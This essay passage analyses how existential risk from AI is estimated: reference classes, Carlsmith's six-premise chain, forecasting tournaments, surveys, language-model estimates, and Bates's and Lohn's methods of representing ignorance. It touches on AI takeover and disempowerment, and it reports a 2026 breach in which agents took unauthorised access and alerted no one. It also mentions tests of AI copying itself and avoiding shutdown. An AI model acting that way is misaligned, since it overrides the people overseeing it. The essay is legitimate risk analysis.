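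Freitas-Groff anticipates a related complaint, that each side will pick the reference class that suits it, known as "reference-class tennis". He answers that some classes are more plausible than others, and that comparing them at least shows which ones a high or low estimate depends on. For example, the only class that implies an extinction risk well above 50% is the megafauna that died out after humans arrived. Anyone who claims a 90% risk on historical grounds therefore has to explain why AI resembles humans more than it resembles every threatening invention so far.

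This use of imperfect classes partly answers the objection. Narayanan and Kapoor concede that similarity is a matter of degree, so it is hard to see why every class should have exactly zero relevance. Breakthrough Journal's *p(Doom) Is Stupid* also criticizes p(doom), but it argues that new risks usually look more like old ones than people admit, which is hard to reconcile with calling AI extinction an event like no other. Several classes together can show only that an extreme estimate needs a special argument. They can't strictly bound the risk, because AI might behave like none of them.

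Researchers can get better counts by choosing smaller harms. *Analyzing the Historical Rate of Catastrophes* lists 11 events that each killed at least 1% of the world's population within a decade, so its estimate can be above zero without relying on a prior. *The problem with P(doom)* (Harford, 2026) describes a project involving Tetlock that asks AI forecasters about losses caused by AI, starting at a billion pounds or a thousand lives. If losses of that size occur, people will be able to observe them and build the kind of record that Narayanan and Kapoor ask for. Extrapolating from a thousand deaths to eight billion would still require a linking assumption.

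The lack of a record is also no reason to prefer a low estimate. Narayanan and Kapoor wrote that restricting AI development is unnecessary and likely to increase existential risk. Another reader objected that if nobody can estimate the risk reliably, they can't be confident in that claim either. Their rule about the burden of proof doesn't support the claim, because it determines only who has to make the argument, not how large the risk is. Applied consistently, the rule would also require AI companies to justify themselves to the people they may be endangering.

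Narayanan and Kapoor also rely on a reference class. They expect AI to take decades to transform the world because electricity and other major technologies spread slowly. In Mounk's *Arvind Narayanan on Why AI Isn’t All That Revolutionary* (2026), Narayanan says that this historical analogy "gives us a lot". They could fairly answer that they are describing a typical outcome and haven't assigned it a probability. But if the history of electricity can support a policy of not restricting AI, a government could reasonably give some weight to the history of the megafauna too.

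## What forecasters disagree about

Disagreement between forecasters can help show which factors in an estimate rest on data. People who study good data on a factor should arrive at similar probabilities, so if careful people stay far apart after reading the same arguments, the data probably don't settle the question. Agreement is weaker evidence that the data do settle it, because people can also agree for bad reasons, such as having read the same few essays.

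Readers can tell where two forecasters disagree only if both assign probabilities to the same steps, because their totals don't show where they differ. Two groups have done this for Carlsmith's six premises.

### Other people's credences for the six premises

Good Judgment is a forecasting company that works with superforecasters, people whose forecasts on resolved questions have been accurate. A group of them reviewed Carlsmith's report under a $231,000 contract with Open Philanthropy, his employer. They first worked alone, then challenged one another's forecasts on a shared platform, and made their last updates in May 2023. Twelve invited reviewers, including philosophers and AI safety researchers, answered almost the same questions, and between ten and twelve of them gave a number for each premise.

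| Premise, by 2070 | Carlsmith | Invited reviewers (median) | Superforecasters (median) | Share of the gap between Carlsmith and superforecasters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feasibility | 65% | 70% | 80% | −6% |
| Incentives | 80% | 80% | 90% | −4% |
| Alignment difficulty | 40% | 58% | 58% | −12% |
| Damaging failures | 65% | 65% | 25% | 30% |
| Disempowerment | 40% | 50% | 5% | 65% |
| Catastrophe | 95% | 85% | 40% | 27% |
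| Product of the six | 5.1% | 9% | 0.2% | 100% |
| Total as stated | 5% | 3% | 1% | |

The last column divides up the gap between Carlsmith and the superforecasters. Because the premises multiply, the gap is a ratio, and taking logarithms turns it into a sum with one term for each premise:

share = ln(a/b) / ln(A/B)

For each premise, a is Carlsmith's credence and b is the superforecasters', while A and B are the products of their six credences. For disempowerment, ln(0.40/0.05) is 2.08 and ln(0.0514/0.0021) is 3.20, so the share is 2.08/3.20, or 65%. A negative share means the superforecasters gave the premise a higher probability than Carlsmith did.

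The superforecasters' medians for the first three premises (feasibility, incentives and alignment difficulty) multiply to 42%, twice Carlsmith's 21%. They were more inclined than he was to expect a world with strong incentives to build systems that are hard to align, but they thought people would probably cope with it. If they had accepted his 40% for disempowerment and kept their other answers, the product of all their medians would have been 1.7% instead of 0.2%.

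About a quarter of the gap comes from the last premise, that permanent disempowerment would be an existential catastrophe. Carlsmith considers this largely a matter of ethics and sees less reason to defer to forecasters on it. That seems right, since a good record of predicting elections is not evidence of good judgement about what makes the future valuable.

These shares are only a rough guide, because medians need not multiply to the median total. Suppose three people answer two questions with 80% and 10%, 10% and 80%, and 20% and 20%. Their totals are 8%, 8% and 4%, so the median total is 8%. But the median answer to each question is 20%, and 20% of 20% is only 4%. The superforecasters' median total was about five times the product of their medians, and the invited reviewers' was about a third of theirs. (The 9.15% median in the interactive version of Carlsmith's chain leaves out a few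 reviewers.)

Comparing two individuals avoids the problem. Eli Lifland's six credences multiply to his total of 30%, and those of another reviewer, Leopold Aschenbrenner, multiply to his total of 0.5%. The disempowerment premise accounts for 34% of the gap between the two totals, more than any other premise. Feasibility is second at 24%, because Aschenbrenner's credence in it was only 25%.

The invited reviewers' answers on disempowerment ranged from below 1% to 95%. Their answers on alignment difficulty ranged from 0.1% to 80%, though only David Thorstad answered below 15%. Thorstad's overall estimate was 0.00002%, and Nate Soares's was above 77%.

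Their comments suggest why they disagree so much about disempowerment. Aschenbrenner expected people to be able to correct misaligned systems fairly easily unless capabilities jumped suddenly or the systems kept up a coordinated deception for a long time. He also expected other AI systems to help. Daniel Kokotajlo, who gave a probability of 95%, saw many ways the world might not get a suitable warning shot. Neither could cite a real incident when they wrote. Some occurred in the summer of 2026, and the agents' failure to alert anyone counts against Aschenbrenner's expectation that AI systems would help. But a breach that people contained within days can't show who is right about one that causes a trillion dollars in damage.

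The superforecasters also answered a question with a much later deadline. Their median estimate of the chance of an existential catastrophe from out-of-control AGI by 2200 was 6%, assuming AGI arrives by 2070. Their median estimate of the chance that AGI arrives by 2070 was 40%. Multiplying the two gives 2.4%, more than double their total for Carlsmith's premises. Some of the apparent disagreement about whether a catastrophe will happen may therefore be about when it would happen.

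### The 2022 tournament

Superforecasters and experts had already disagreed in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022. The 169 participants worked in teams and could win prizes for persuasive reasoning. Hadshar, who later graded the evidence on misalignment, helped to write up the AI results:

| AI-caused harm by 2100 | Superforecasters | AI experts |
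|---|---|---|
| More than 10% of humans die within five years | 2.13% | 12% |
| Fewer than 5,000 humans remain | 0.38% | 3% |

A survey after the tournament suggests that part of the gap comes from timing. Among respondents, the experts' median forecast for AI-caused extinction by 2100 had been about nine times the superforecasters' (2% against 0.225%). When respondents were asked to assume that AGI would arrive by 2070, the ratio fell to six (6% against 1%). With the deadline also moved to 2200, it fell to 2.3 (7% against 3%). But the later questions didn't specify AI as the cause, so some of the narrowing may come from other risks that both groups had in mind.

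Neither group persuaded the other. In *The Extinction Tournament*, Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten and had put the risk of extinction from AI at 33%, looked for reasons to doubt the results. He suggested that many participants were new to the arguments about AI and couldn't absorb them in a couple of months while also discussing a dozen other questions. One forecaster who took part later said that their subgroup hardly argued at all. If the disagreement was due to unfamiliarity and too little debate, more time and better opponents should have reduced it.

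### Eight weeks of argument about AI

The institute tested this in April and May 2023 through an "adversarial collaboration", described in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues. It brought together 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, and 11 people concerned about AI, most of whom were recommended by Open Philanthropy staff and others in the effective altruism community. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31. Participants read background material, argued on a forum, and held one-to-one video calls in which each had to summarise the other's view.

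The question was whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. This meant human extinction, or a collapse that, for at least a million years, keeps either the population below one million or the world economy below $1 trillion a year. An AI takeover that left billions of people alive and prosperous, but powerless, wouldn't count, although it would satisfy Carlsmith's disempowerment premise.

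The concerned group's median forecast fell from 25% to 20% over the project, and the sceptics' rose from 0.1% to 0.12%. Some accounts give the starting medians rather than the final ones. The ratio between the groups fell from 250 to 167, but much of this small change had little to do with the debate. Six concerned participants lowered their forecasts, and three of them said this was because governments and the public had begun to take AI risk seriously after the release of GPT-4. Among the sceptics, five raised their forecasts and four lowered them.

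By the end, each group could summarise the other's best arguments in much the same terms as the other group did, so misunderstanding is an unlikely explanation for the gap between their forecasts. The study can show why the two groups disagree, but the size of the gap isn't a measure of disagreement among forecasters in general, because the organisers chose sceptics who had given extinction less than 1% in the tournament and concerned participants whom they expected to give it more than 10%.

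### Questions that would change their minds

Participants looked for cruxes, which are questions that would be answered by 2030 and whose answers would change their estimates for 2100. They made forecasts on 33 questions, chosen from about 250 ideas. One of the best was whether METR or a similar group would find that an AI system could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown. Rosenberg and colleagues compared pairs of one sceptic and one concerned participant. They calculated that, for the median pair, the answer would reduce the gap of 22.7 percentage points between their estimates by about 1.2 points on average, or roughly 5%.

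That figure is an average over both answers, weighted by how likely the participants thought each one. An event that would matter a lot can therefore score poorly because nobody expects it. There is also a mathematical limit on how much sceptics can expect to change their minds, because a person's current probability has to equal the average of the probabilities they expect to hold later. Someone at 0.1% today can give themselves at most a 10% chance of being at 1% or higher in 2030, since a greater chance would already put them above 0.1%. A 5% reduction therefore partly reflects how confident the sceptics were, and doesn't prove that evidence from the next few years is irrelevant.

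The two groups also wanted different evidence. The concerned participants expected their forecasts to change most in response to evidence about alignment and research on it. The sceptics expected this of evidence about lethal technologies and demonstrations of AI systems seeking power in harmful ways. Neither group expected near-term economic effects or many kinds of progress in capabilities to change their forecasts much. Better benchmarks may therefore not settle the debate, even though capabilities are the factor that researchers measure best.

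People can interpret even the same result differently. Rosenberg and colleagues note that if a question asks whether an AI will resist being shut down, someone who already thinks AI is dangerous may picture a system defying a government, while a sceptic may picture a harmless event that only technically meets the definition. The Hugging Face breach can be read either way. The agents took access nobody had given them, as one part of the METR question requires, but they did it in a hacking test with safeguards switched off. Asking the same 22 people for new forecasts would be an easy way to find out whether the breach was the kind of demonstration the sceptics had in mind.

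METR's *Forecasting impacts of AI acceleration* (2025) reports that researchers have made some progress in measuring whether AI can do AI research, but that experts disagree about what the results would imply. Some expect automated research to transform the economy, and others doubt that the effects would be so dramatic.

### The long-run beliefs behind the gap

The groups nearly agreed on how likely AI was to exceed human cognitive performance in more than 95% of economically relevant domains by 2100. The sceptics' median probability was 90%, and the concerned group's was 88%. But they disagreed about when AI would displace humans as the main force determining the future, with a median answer of 2045 in the concerned group and 2450 among the sceptics.

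The 405 years between these dates probably show their disagreement most clearly. Some sceptics thought AI would also need strong physical abilities, or that a long tail of tasks would still require people. The Forecasting Research Institute says it still lacks a good explanation for the gap between powerful AI and AI that runs the world. Carlsmith's chain has the same gap, since a system can meet his definition of APS without being able to disempower anyone.

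The groups' forecasts also differed because they held different beliefs about how often AI systems would develop goals that could lead to extinction, how hard it would remain to kill everyone, and how well society would respond. The difficulty of killing the last survivors explains only part of the disagreement, because the groups' median forecasts for the death of more than 60% of humanity within five years were still 32% and 1%.

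The two groups' forecasts for the next thousand years were much closer. The concerned group gave a 40% chance, and the sceptics 30%, to at least one of several very bad outcomes, including extinction, the loss of half the population through misalignment, and very low human well-being. These figures show that many of the sceptics didn't think AI was safe, but not that the groups agreed about extinction, because the outcomes are broader than existential catastrophe.

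These beliefs came from different starting points. The sceptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly. The concerned group started from what happened to large mammals when humans arrived, the reference class that gave Freitas-Groff his highest estimates. They were also more willing than the sceptics to trust theoretical arguments with many steps.

In the comments under the institute's summary, one reader suggested, in effect, that anyone who predicts a break with the past has to rely on theory, because the historical record can't contain that break. Another agreed that this was probably why the concerned group argues as it does, but said that long arguments about the future are usually wrong, and that this argument's failure to persuade people with good forecasting records is strong evidence against it. The second reader is right that having to rely on theory doesn't make a theory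 more reliable. But the sceptics' starting point is also a theory, because slow change in the past is evidence about AI only if AI will resemble what came before.

### Panels and surveys since then

More recent figures come from larger groups, and they seem to contradict one another because people were asked different questions. The institute now runs a regular panel of AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* gives the panel's forecasts from 19 May to 10 June 2026. Researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology ran a Delphi study, in which experts rate risks anonymously over several rounds and see one another's reasoning between rounds. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports the results. Harford also reports forecasts from the Automatic AI Risks Outlook, the project involving Tetlock in which AI systems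 make the forecasts.

| Who answered | Harm | Deadline | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Institute's experts, slow AI progress | AI kills over 10% of people within five years | 2030, 2050, 2100 | 0.08%, 1%, 2% |
| Institute's experts, rapid AI progress | The same | 2030, 2050, 2100 | 1%, 5%, 10% |
| AI forecasters | AI kills about a tenth of the world's population | 2030, 2050 | Under 0.5%, under 5% |
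| 272 experts in the Delphi study | Over a million deaths, over $100 billion in losses, or comparable damage | 2030 | Over 10% for each of 18 risks |

The institute's experts gave separate estimates for two scenarios. In the slow scenario, AI is still only a capable assistant in 2030, while in the rapid one it matches or surpasses the best humans at cognitive and physical tasks. The probability of catastrophe is about 12 times as high in the rapid scenario for 2030, and five times as high for 2050 and 2100. Time horizons and similar measurements can help show which scenario is happening, so they could change the experts' estimates a good deal. The experts would still have to judge what happens in each scenario, and they disagreed about whether smaller disasters would lead to protective measures before one killed a tenth of humanity.

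Superforecasters usually give lower estimates than experts, but for smaller harms the order reverses. The panel's superforecasters gave a 70% chance of an AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage by 2050, and its experts gave 62%. The institute's chief executive says the two groups have also been relatively close so far on biological and cyber misuse. They disagree mainly about enormous harms caused by loss of control. Similar medians show only weak agreement, however, because individual forecasters' estimates of biological risk differed by a factor of hundreds.

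The Delphi study's figures are much higher because its threshold is much lower. It counts a million deaths, whereas a tenth of humanity is about 800 million people. According to IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn*, civilisation-scale damage to democracy or privacy also counted. The 10% figures assume business as usual. With practical mitigations, five of the 24 risks stayed above 10%: dangerous capabilities; weapons and cyberattacks; environmental harm; inequality and unemployment; and concentration of power.

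Even so, the Delphi figures are hard to reconcile with the institute's. If 18 independent risks each had a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030, the chance that at least one did would be 1 − 0.9¹⁸, or 85%. The institute's experts gave their smaller event a 62% chance of happening by 2050 and thought that, if it did happen, there was a one-in-four chance it would come by 2031, which implies roughly 16% by 2031. The Delphi risks overlap heavily, so 85% is too high, and slow harms such as unemployment wouldn't qualify as an event in the institute's question. The Delphi format may also have raised the estimates, because experts spread their probability over five levels of severity, and a person with no idea who spread it evenly would put 20% on the worst one.

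The largest surveys ask researchers for a single number. In the 2023 survey by AI Impacts, 1,321 researchers estimated the probability that future AI advances cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The median was 5%, but a minority gave very high figures, which raised the mean to 16.2%. The middle 90% of answers ran from 0% to 70%. This version of the question has no deadline, so two people who agree completely could give different answers if one is thinking of the next 30 years and the other of the next thousand.

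Hanania's *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?* reports a December 2024 survey in which a quarter of researchers put extinction or extreme disempowerment at 1% or less, the median was 10%, and a quarter put it at 25% or more. The higher median shows researchers have become more worried only if comparable people answered the same question in both surveys. Either way, the spread within each survey is far larger than the difference between the medians.

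### When language models agree

Language models' estimates vary far less than researchers' do. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (Kauk, 2026) reports the answers of 241 models from 33 developers to the 2023 survey question. The median was 10%, and the middle 90% of answers fell between 3.5% and 15.8%. The standard deviation was 4.6 percentage points, compared with 23 among the researchers.

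It would be a mistake to count this as 241 votes for 10%. The models learned from overlapping collections of text, which probably include the surveys and the arguments about them, and companies then trained them to answer in similar ways. In 18% of their explanations, models mentioned surveys, experts, forecasters or the like. Where n answers share a correlation ρ, averaging them is worth only as much as averaging this many independent ones:

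n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

If the errors of 241 models had a pairwise correlation of 0.5, a number invented for illustration, their average would be about as informative as the average of two independent forecasts. Even two is too high, because the calculation leaves out errors that all the models share. If the published numbers they all learned from are too high or too low, adding more models doesn't correct the error.

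Kauk found some variation that simple copying wouldn't predict. More expensive models gave higher answers, with a typical model's estimate rising from about 7% at the lowest prices to 13% at the highest. But newer models didn't give higher answers than older ones, and longer reasoning hardly changed the estimate. Kauk suggests testing whether the pattern holds when developers leave published estimates out of the training data. Until someone runs that test, it is best to treat a model's 10% as a reflection of what people have written.

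The AI forecasters in Harford's account deserve more attention because similar systems have been right about other things. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* says that AI forecasters now equal or beat the best humans at ordinary forecasting questions. About a year earlier, though, the Forecasting Research Institute had found that they did significantly worse on conditional questions, which ask how likely one event is if another happens, as each premise in a chain like Carlsmith's does.

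### Whether accuracy carries over

Forecasters who do well on measurable questions don't agree very well about catastrophe. If they did, that would be a reason to trust their view. Samotsvety, a forecasting group whose members have strong records, published a 25% forecast for AI risk, about ten times the Metaculus estimate at the time. Most of its members had read Carlsmith's report, and the group admits leaning somewhat towards effective altruism. Several of the concerned participants in the institute's collaboration also had strong records on short-run questions.

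Forecasters' track records come from questions with much shorter horizons than 2100. In the competition that compared superforecasters with other participants, the average question stayed open for 214 days. Tetlock has found that experts can still beat simple extrapolation over 25 years on some subjects, but their forecasts are much less accurate than over two years. Nobody has comparable evidence for forecasts that run to the end of the century.

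The record on AI itself is mixed. In the 2022 tournament, the superforecasters expected an AI system to win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2035, and the experts expected it in 2030. AI systems reached gold-medal standard in 2025, ten years before the superforecasters' date and five years before the experts'. By 2026, superforecasters no longer expected slower progress than experts did. In *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, the Forecasting Research Institute reports that experts expected the longest 80% time horizon at the end of the year to be 3.4 hours, and superforecasters expected 3.5. The superforecasters' median date for an eight-hour horizon was 2028, two years before the experts'.

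When the groups give almost the same answer to a question, the result can't show which group to believe about extinction, however accurately it is measured. Similarly, the tournament's organisers found that individuals who were strongly worried about AI made unusually extreme forecasts for the long run but not for the short run. Scoring the short-run forecasts would therefore do little to separate them from the other forecasters.

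Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* scores forecasts on AI benchmarks and on real-world effects such as cyberattacks. That is the right kind of exercise, but the respondents tended to expect a high risk of catastrophe, so the results can't show whether sceptics would have done better.

Because forecasts about 2100 can't be checked yet, the tournament scored people on its long-run questions by how well they predicted what other participants would say. The people who did this best also gave lower risks. The top fifth of the experts put extinction from AI by 2100 at 0.24%, while the median for all the experts was 3%. This would favour the sceptics if people who are good at predicting others' forecasts are also good at predicting events that far ahead. But the top fifth contained only five experts. The superforecasters' higher scores came from predicting one another,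 and they are a small community whose members have often discussed forecasts together.

*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) found that disagreement between experts accounts for about half of the total variation in the panel's forecasts. The other half is the uncertainty experts express about their own answers, so a great deal of uncertainty would remain even if there were a reliable way to pick the best expert.

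Most of the collaboration's near-term questions resolve in 2030, when it will be clear which side forecast them better. The Forecasting Research Institute leaves open how much that result should affect anyone's trust in the same people's estimates for 2100. Reaching 2030 without a catastrophe will be almost no evidence about which side's estimate for 2100 is better. If a 20% risk were spread evenly from 2023 to 2100, the chance of reaching 2030 without a catastrophe would be about 98%. With the sceptics' estimate of 0.12%, it would be over 99.9%.

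## Ways to show ignorance in an estimate

A single number doesn't show how well supported it is. Carlsmith's 5.1% would look the same whether he had measured all six premises or guessed them. Alex Bates, a health economist, and Andrew Lohn, of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), have each proposed a way to show in the result when support is weak. Bates replaces the single number for each premise with the whole range of numbers people give. Lohn reports the evidence for a claim separately from the evidence against it, which shows how much evidence is missing.

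### Bates's simulation

For *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*, Bates surveyed 42 readers of online communities that discuss AI risk, 14 of whom considered themselves at least marginally expert. He adapted Carlsmith's chain to ask how likely an out-of-control AGI is to cause a catastrophe, given that somebody builds AGI. His version drops the feasibility premise and the 2070 deadline and adds a premise that nobody deliberately orders the system to do something catastrophic. When he averaged the answers to each question and multiplied the six averages, he got 18.7%.

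Bates then ran a simulation, using a method that Anders Sandberg, Eric Drexler and Toby Ord had developed to explain why we see no sign of aliens. The simulation picked one respondent's answer at random, separately for each of the six questions, and multiplied the six answers together. It did this 5,000 times. About half of the products were below 3%, and around one in 20 was 50% or higher. Their geometric mean was about 1.6%, which Bates presents as the best estimate of the risk. Open Philanthropy gave the essay a third prize in its 2023 contest on AI worldviews, though the judges didn't endorse every conclusion in the winning entries.

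Many of the totals are low because high and low answers don't cancel out in a product. If the typical answer to every question is 60%, six typical answers multiply to 4.7%. Replacing one of them with 10% cuts the total to 0.8%, a sixfold drop, while replacing one with 100%, the maximum, raises it only to 7.8%. With six questions, there is a good chance that at least one draw will be very low, and no other single draw can make up for it.

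### Which average gives the risk

Bates takes the geometric mean of odds, where an event with probability p has odds of p/(1 − p). To average n odds, he multiplies them together, takes the nth root, and converts the result back to a probability. The ordinary (arithmetic) mean of the same 5,000 totals is 9.65%, about six times as high as his geometric mean.

When exactly one of several possibilities is true, as with Freitas-Groff's reference classes, the arithmetic mean of their risks gives the expected risk. Suppose an airline has two planes that look identical, but one has a 0.1% chance of crashing on its next flight and the other has a 20% chance. A passenger who boards one at random has a 10% chance of crashing, which is the arithmetic mean. The geometric mean of the odds gives 1.6%, and an insurer who based premiums on that figure would charge too little to cover its expected losses.

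Bates describes his 5,000 totals as worlds we might live in. If they are, each has the same weight, and the expected risk is their average, 9.65%. He can still be right that we probably live in a world with a risk below 3%, because a minority of high totals can raise the average well above that.

The geometric mean is easier to justify when the numbers are several people's considered forecasts of the same event. It treats 1% and 0.01% as very different opinions, while the ordinary average hardly distinguishes them. But Bates's totals aren't anybody's forecasts, because each one mixes answers from up to six people. Bates says one could argue about whether 1.6% gives fair betting odds, and that he cares more about the spread than about any average.

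When a computer draws each answer independently, the average of the products equals the product of the averages, apart from random noise, so the simulation itself doesn't lower the ordinary average. Bates later multiplied the ordinary averages for the six questions and got 9.74%, almost the same as the simulation's 9.65%. His original 18.7% was higher because he had averaged the answers to each question geometrically, which gave a different weight to extreme answers. Uncertainty about the premises therefore widens the range of totals without reducing the expected risk.

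Drawing the answers independently is a more serious problem because it ignores correlation between premises, as multiplying separate credences can in Carlsmith's chain. Respondents who disagree about something basic, such as how hard alignment is, will differ in the same direction on several premises, and mixing their answers at random lowers the ordinary average. Bates lists this among the main weaknesses of his method. When he kept each respondent's six answers together, the ordinary average rose to about 17.3% and the geometric mean to about 2.3%. Some respondents skipped questions, so the comparison with the simulation isn't exact, but the same survey can produce estimates from 1.6% to 17.3%, depending on how someone combines the answers.

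A single total of zero would also make the geometric mean zero, whatever the other 4,999 were. Bates avoided this by changing answers of 0% to 1% and answers of 100% to 99%, which is sensible but arbitrary. When he reran the simulation without the most extreme answers, the geometric mean rose from 1.6% to about 7%.

The spread of the totals is more useful than the 1.6%. An average of 10% could mean that the risk is about 10% in every world we might live in, or that it is very low in most of them and very high in a few. Bates argues that funders should plan for both low-risk and high-risk worlds and spend much more on finding out which kind we live in. He compared the totals below 3% with those above 35% and concluded that the most useful premise to investigate is whether people could contain a power-seeking system. This is Carlsmith's disempowerment premise, which also accounts for most of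 the gap between Carlsmith's estimate and the superforecasters'.

However, the spread measures only how much the respondents disagree. If all 42 had answered 40% to every question without any evidence, the simulation would have produced the same total 5,000 times. The spread also can't distinguish a respondent who says 50% after careful study from one who says 50% because they have no idea. Bates thinks the weakest part of his argument is the assumption that a survey of people interested in AI risk gives a reliable distribution for the risk itself.

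### Belief, Plausibility and ignorance

Lohn (2026), in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, distinguishes having no idea from thinking the chances are even. His example is a six-sided die with three visible faces, one with a star and two blank, and three faces nobody has seen. Someone might reasonably put the probability of rolling a star at 1/3, because a third of the visible faces have one. But only one of the six faces is known to have a star, so the evidence for a star is 1/6, which Lohn calls the Belief. Up to four faces could have a star, so the Plausibility, the share not ruled out by the evidence, is 4/6. The difference of 3/6 is ignorance, which corresponds to the three unseen faces.

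These terms come from an established branch of mathematics called Dempster–Shafer theory. "Belief" is slightly misleading in ordinary English, since it refers to the strength of the evidence and not to what somebody happens to think. For AI risk, Lohn writes an expert's view as a triplet [C, N, I]. C is certainty that a catastrophe will happen, N is certainty that it won't, and I is ignorance. The three add up to 1, and

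Belief = C

Plausibility = 1 − N = C + I

probability = C / (C + N)

For the die, the triplet is [1/6, 2/6, 3/6], and the last formula gives the 1/3 that someone would estimate from the visible faces.

Very different triplets can produce the same probability. Lohn gives two for the 25% forecast that the concerned group started with in the Forecasting Research Institute's collaboration:

| Triplet | Probability | Belief | Plausibility |
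|---|---|---|---|
| [0.25, 0.75, 0] | 25% | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| [0.001, 0.003, 0.996] | 25% | 0.001 | 0.997 |

An expert with the first triplet has complete evidence and knows that the chance of catastrophe is one in four. An expert with the second has almost no evidence, and the little there is points three to one against catastrophe. More research on the size of the risk would be pointless in the first case but could completely change the estimate in the second, so a government should treat the two differently.

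The sceptics in that collaboration started at 0.1%, but Lohn shows that they could have had the same evidence for catastrophe as the concerned group. The triplets [0.0005, 0.4995, 0.5] and [0.0005, 0.0015, 0.998] give probabilities of 0.1% and 25%, though both have a Belief of 0.0005. The two groups would then disagree only about the evidence against catastrophe and about how much they don't know. From the groups' stated reasons, Lohn expects instead that the concerned participants had more evidence for catastrophe in mind and the sceptics more against it, but nobody asked them the questions that would show this.

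### A chain with one measured and one argued premise

Lohn applies triplets to a single claim, but they can also show the effect of combining a well-measured premise with a poorly supported one in the same chain. In an example with invented numbers, the first premise might be that companies build highly capable agents, with the triplet [0.90, 0.02, 0.08]. The second might be that people fail to stop those agents from taking control, with the triplet [0.05, 0.15, 0.80] if the first premise is true.

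The evidence supports the whole chain only where it supports both premises, and it leaves the chain open only where it rules out neither. If the evidence for the two premises is independent,

Belief = C₁ × C₂ = 0.90 × 0.05 = 0.045

Plausibility = (1 − N₁) × (1 − N₂) = 0.98 × 0.85 = 0.833

Now imagine that researchers have enough money to remove all the ignorance about one of the premises:

| What researchers resolve | First premise | Second premise | Belief | Plausibility |
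|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | [0.90, 0.02, 0.08] | [0.05, 0.15, 0.80] | 0.045 | 0.833 |
| The first premise | [0.98, 0.02, 0] | [0.05, 0.15, 0.80] | 0.049 | 0.833 |
| The second premise | [0.90, 0.02, 0.08] | [0.25, 0.75, 0] | 0.225 | 0.245 |

Perfect data on the measured premise barely changes the gap between Belief and Plausibility, while resolving the argued premise shrinks it from 0.788 to 0.020. A single probability doesn't show this difference, because converting each triplet to a probability and multiplying gives about 24.5% in all three rows.

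The last row shows only one possible result. If researchers found that all the missing evidence about the second premise pointed towards catastrophe, its triplet would become [0.85, 0.15, 0], and the chain would have a Belief of 0.765 and a Plausibility of 0.833. If it all pointed the other way, the chain's Belief would be 0.045 and its Plausibility 0.049. The wide gap in the first row shows that the total could end up almost anywhere between these extremes.

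Correlated premises and the multiple-stage fallacy can distort this chain, just as they can distort Carlsmith's. If six premises each have the values [0.3, 0.2, 0.5], the evidence slightly favours every one, but their joint Belief is 0.0007 and their joint Plausibility is 0.26.

### What the triplets leave unsolved

An expert still has to supply the numbers. Lohn acknowledges that Belief and Plausibility are "attempts to quantify the unknowable", and that policymakers should be as sceptical of them as of probabilities. He thinks they could be less accurate than probabilities, because analysts have had more practice at estimating those, or more accurate, if it is easier to judge an expert's reliability than the truth of the expert's claim. Settling the question would take more catastrophes than he hopes will ever happen. The argument in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable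 to inform policy* applies to triplets too, since an expert who can't justify one number to a sceptic is unlikely to be able to justify three.

Analysts can't avoid the problem by working out triplets from published probabilities. In one of Lohn's examples, two experts with independent evidence are 15% and 20% certain of catastrophe. If the rest of each triplet is ignorance, neither expert has any evidence against catastrophe, and their combined Belief is 0.32. If the rest is certainty of no catastrophe, their combined Belief is 0.03 or 0.042, depending on the combination rule. The analyst's guess about what the experts meant changes the combined Belief by a factor of about eight or more.

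The two rules differ in how they treat conflict, which is the share of the evidence on which the experts contradict each other. Dempster's rule discards the conflict and scales up the rest, while Yager's rule counts the conflict as ignorance. They give similar results when the experts admit to a lot of ignorance, but not when confident experts disagree. In an extreme, invented case, one expert's triplet is [0.99, 0.01, 0] and the other's is [0.01, 0.99, 0]. Dempster's rule gives [0.5, 0.5, 0], which means even odds and no ignorance. Yager's rule gives [0.01, 0.01, 0.98], which is almost total ignorance. Yager's answer seems much more sensible, because at least one of the experts must be badly wrong and nobody knows which.

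Both rules also assume that each expert brings independent evidence. Lohn combines the triplets [0.045, 0.255, 0.7] and [0.06, 0.24, 0.7] and gets a Belief of about 0.08, which is higher than either expert's, because two separate pieces of weak evidence are stronger than one. If both experts had read the same articles, he would instead use logarithmic pooling, which is closer to averaging and gives 0.052. People who estimate AI risk have often read the same few essays, so pooling is usually the safer choice. Lohn says an important shortcoming of the approach is that no technique is always best and some cases lead to paradoxical results.

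A high Plausibility is also easy to misread. Lohn expects that the figures for AI may be alarmingly large and may motivate more aggressive policy. But a made-up disaster with no evidence for or against it has the triplet [0, 0, 1] and a Plausibility of 1. The number is high because nobody has looked for evidence against the disaster, which is a reason to start looking but not yet a reason to spend heavily on prevention.

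Finally, a government may have to decide before anyone can reduce the ignorance. The invented $50 billion safety measure from the discussion of reference classes was worth buying if the risk was above 0.5%. In the two-premise chain, Belief is 4.5% and Plausibility is 83.3%. If these can serve as lower and upper limits on the probability, which Lohn warns isn't always the case, the measure is worth buying even at the lower limit. With the triplet [0.001, 0.003, 0.996], the limits are 0.1% and 99.7%, and the 0.5% threshold lies between them. Lohn's formula turns that triplet into 25%, while splitting the ignorance evenly between catastrophe and no catastrophe gives 49.9%. Either number would justify the measure, but that justification would come almost entirely from the choice of formula.

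Lohn wants policymakers to keep asking for probabilities, but also to ask how strong the evidence is that the catastrophe will happen and how strong the evidence is that it won't. These questions take almost no effort to ask, and an expert who has to answer both will find it harder to present a guess as a finding.
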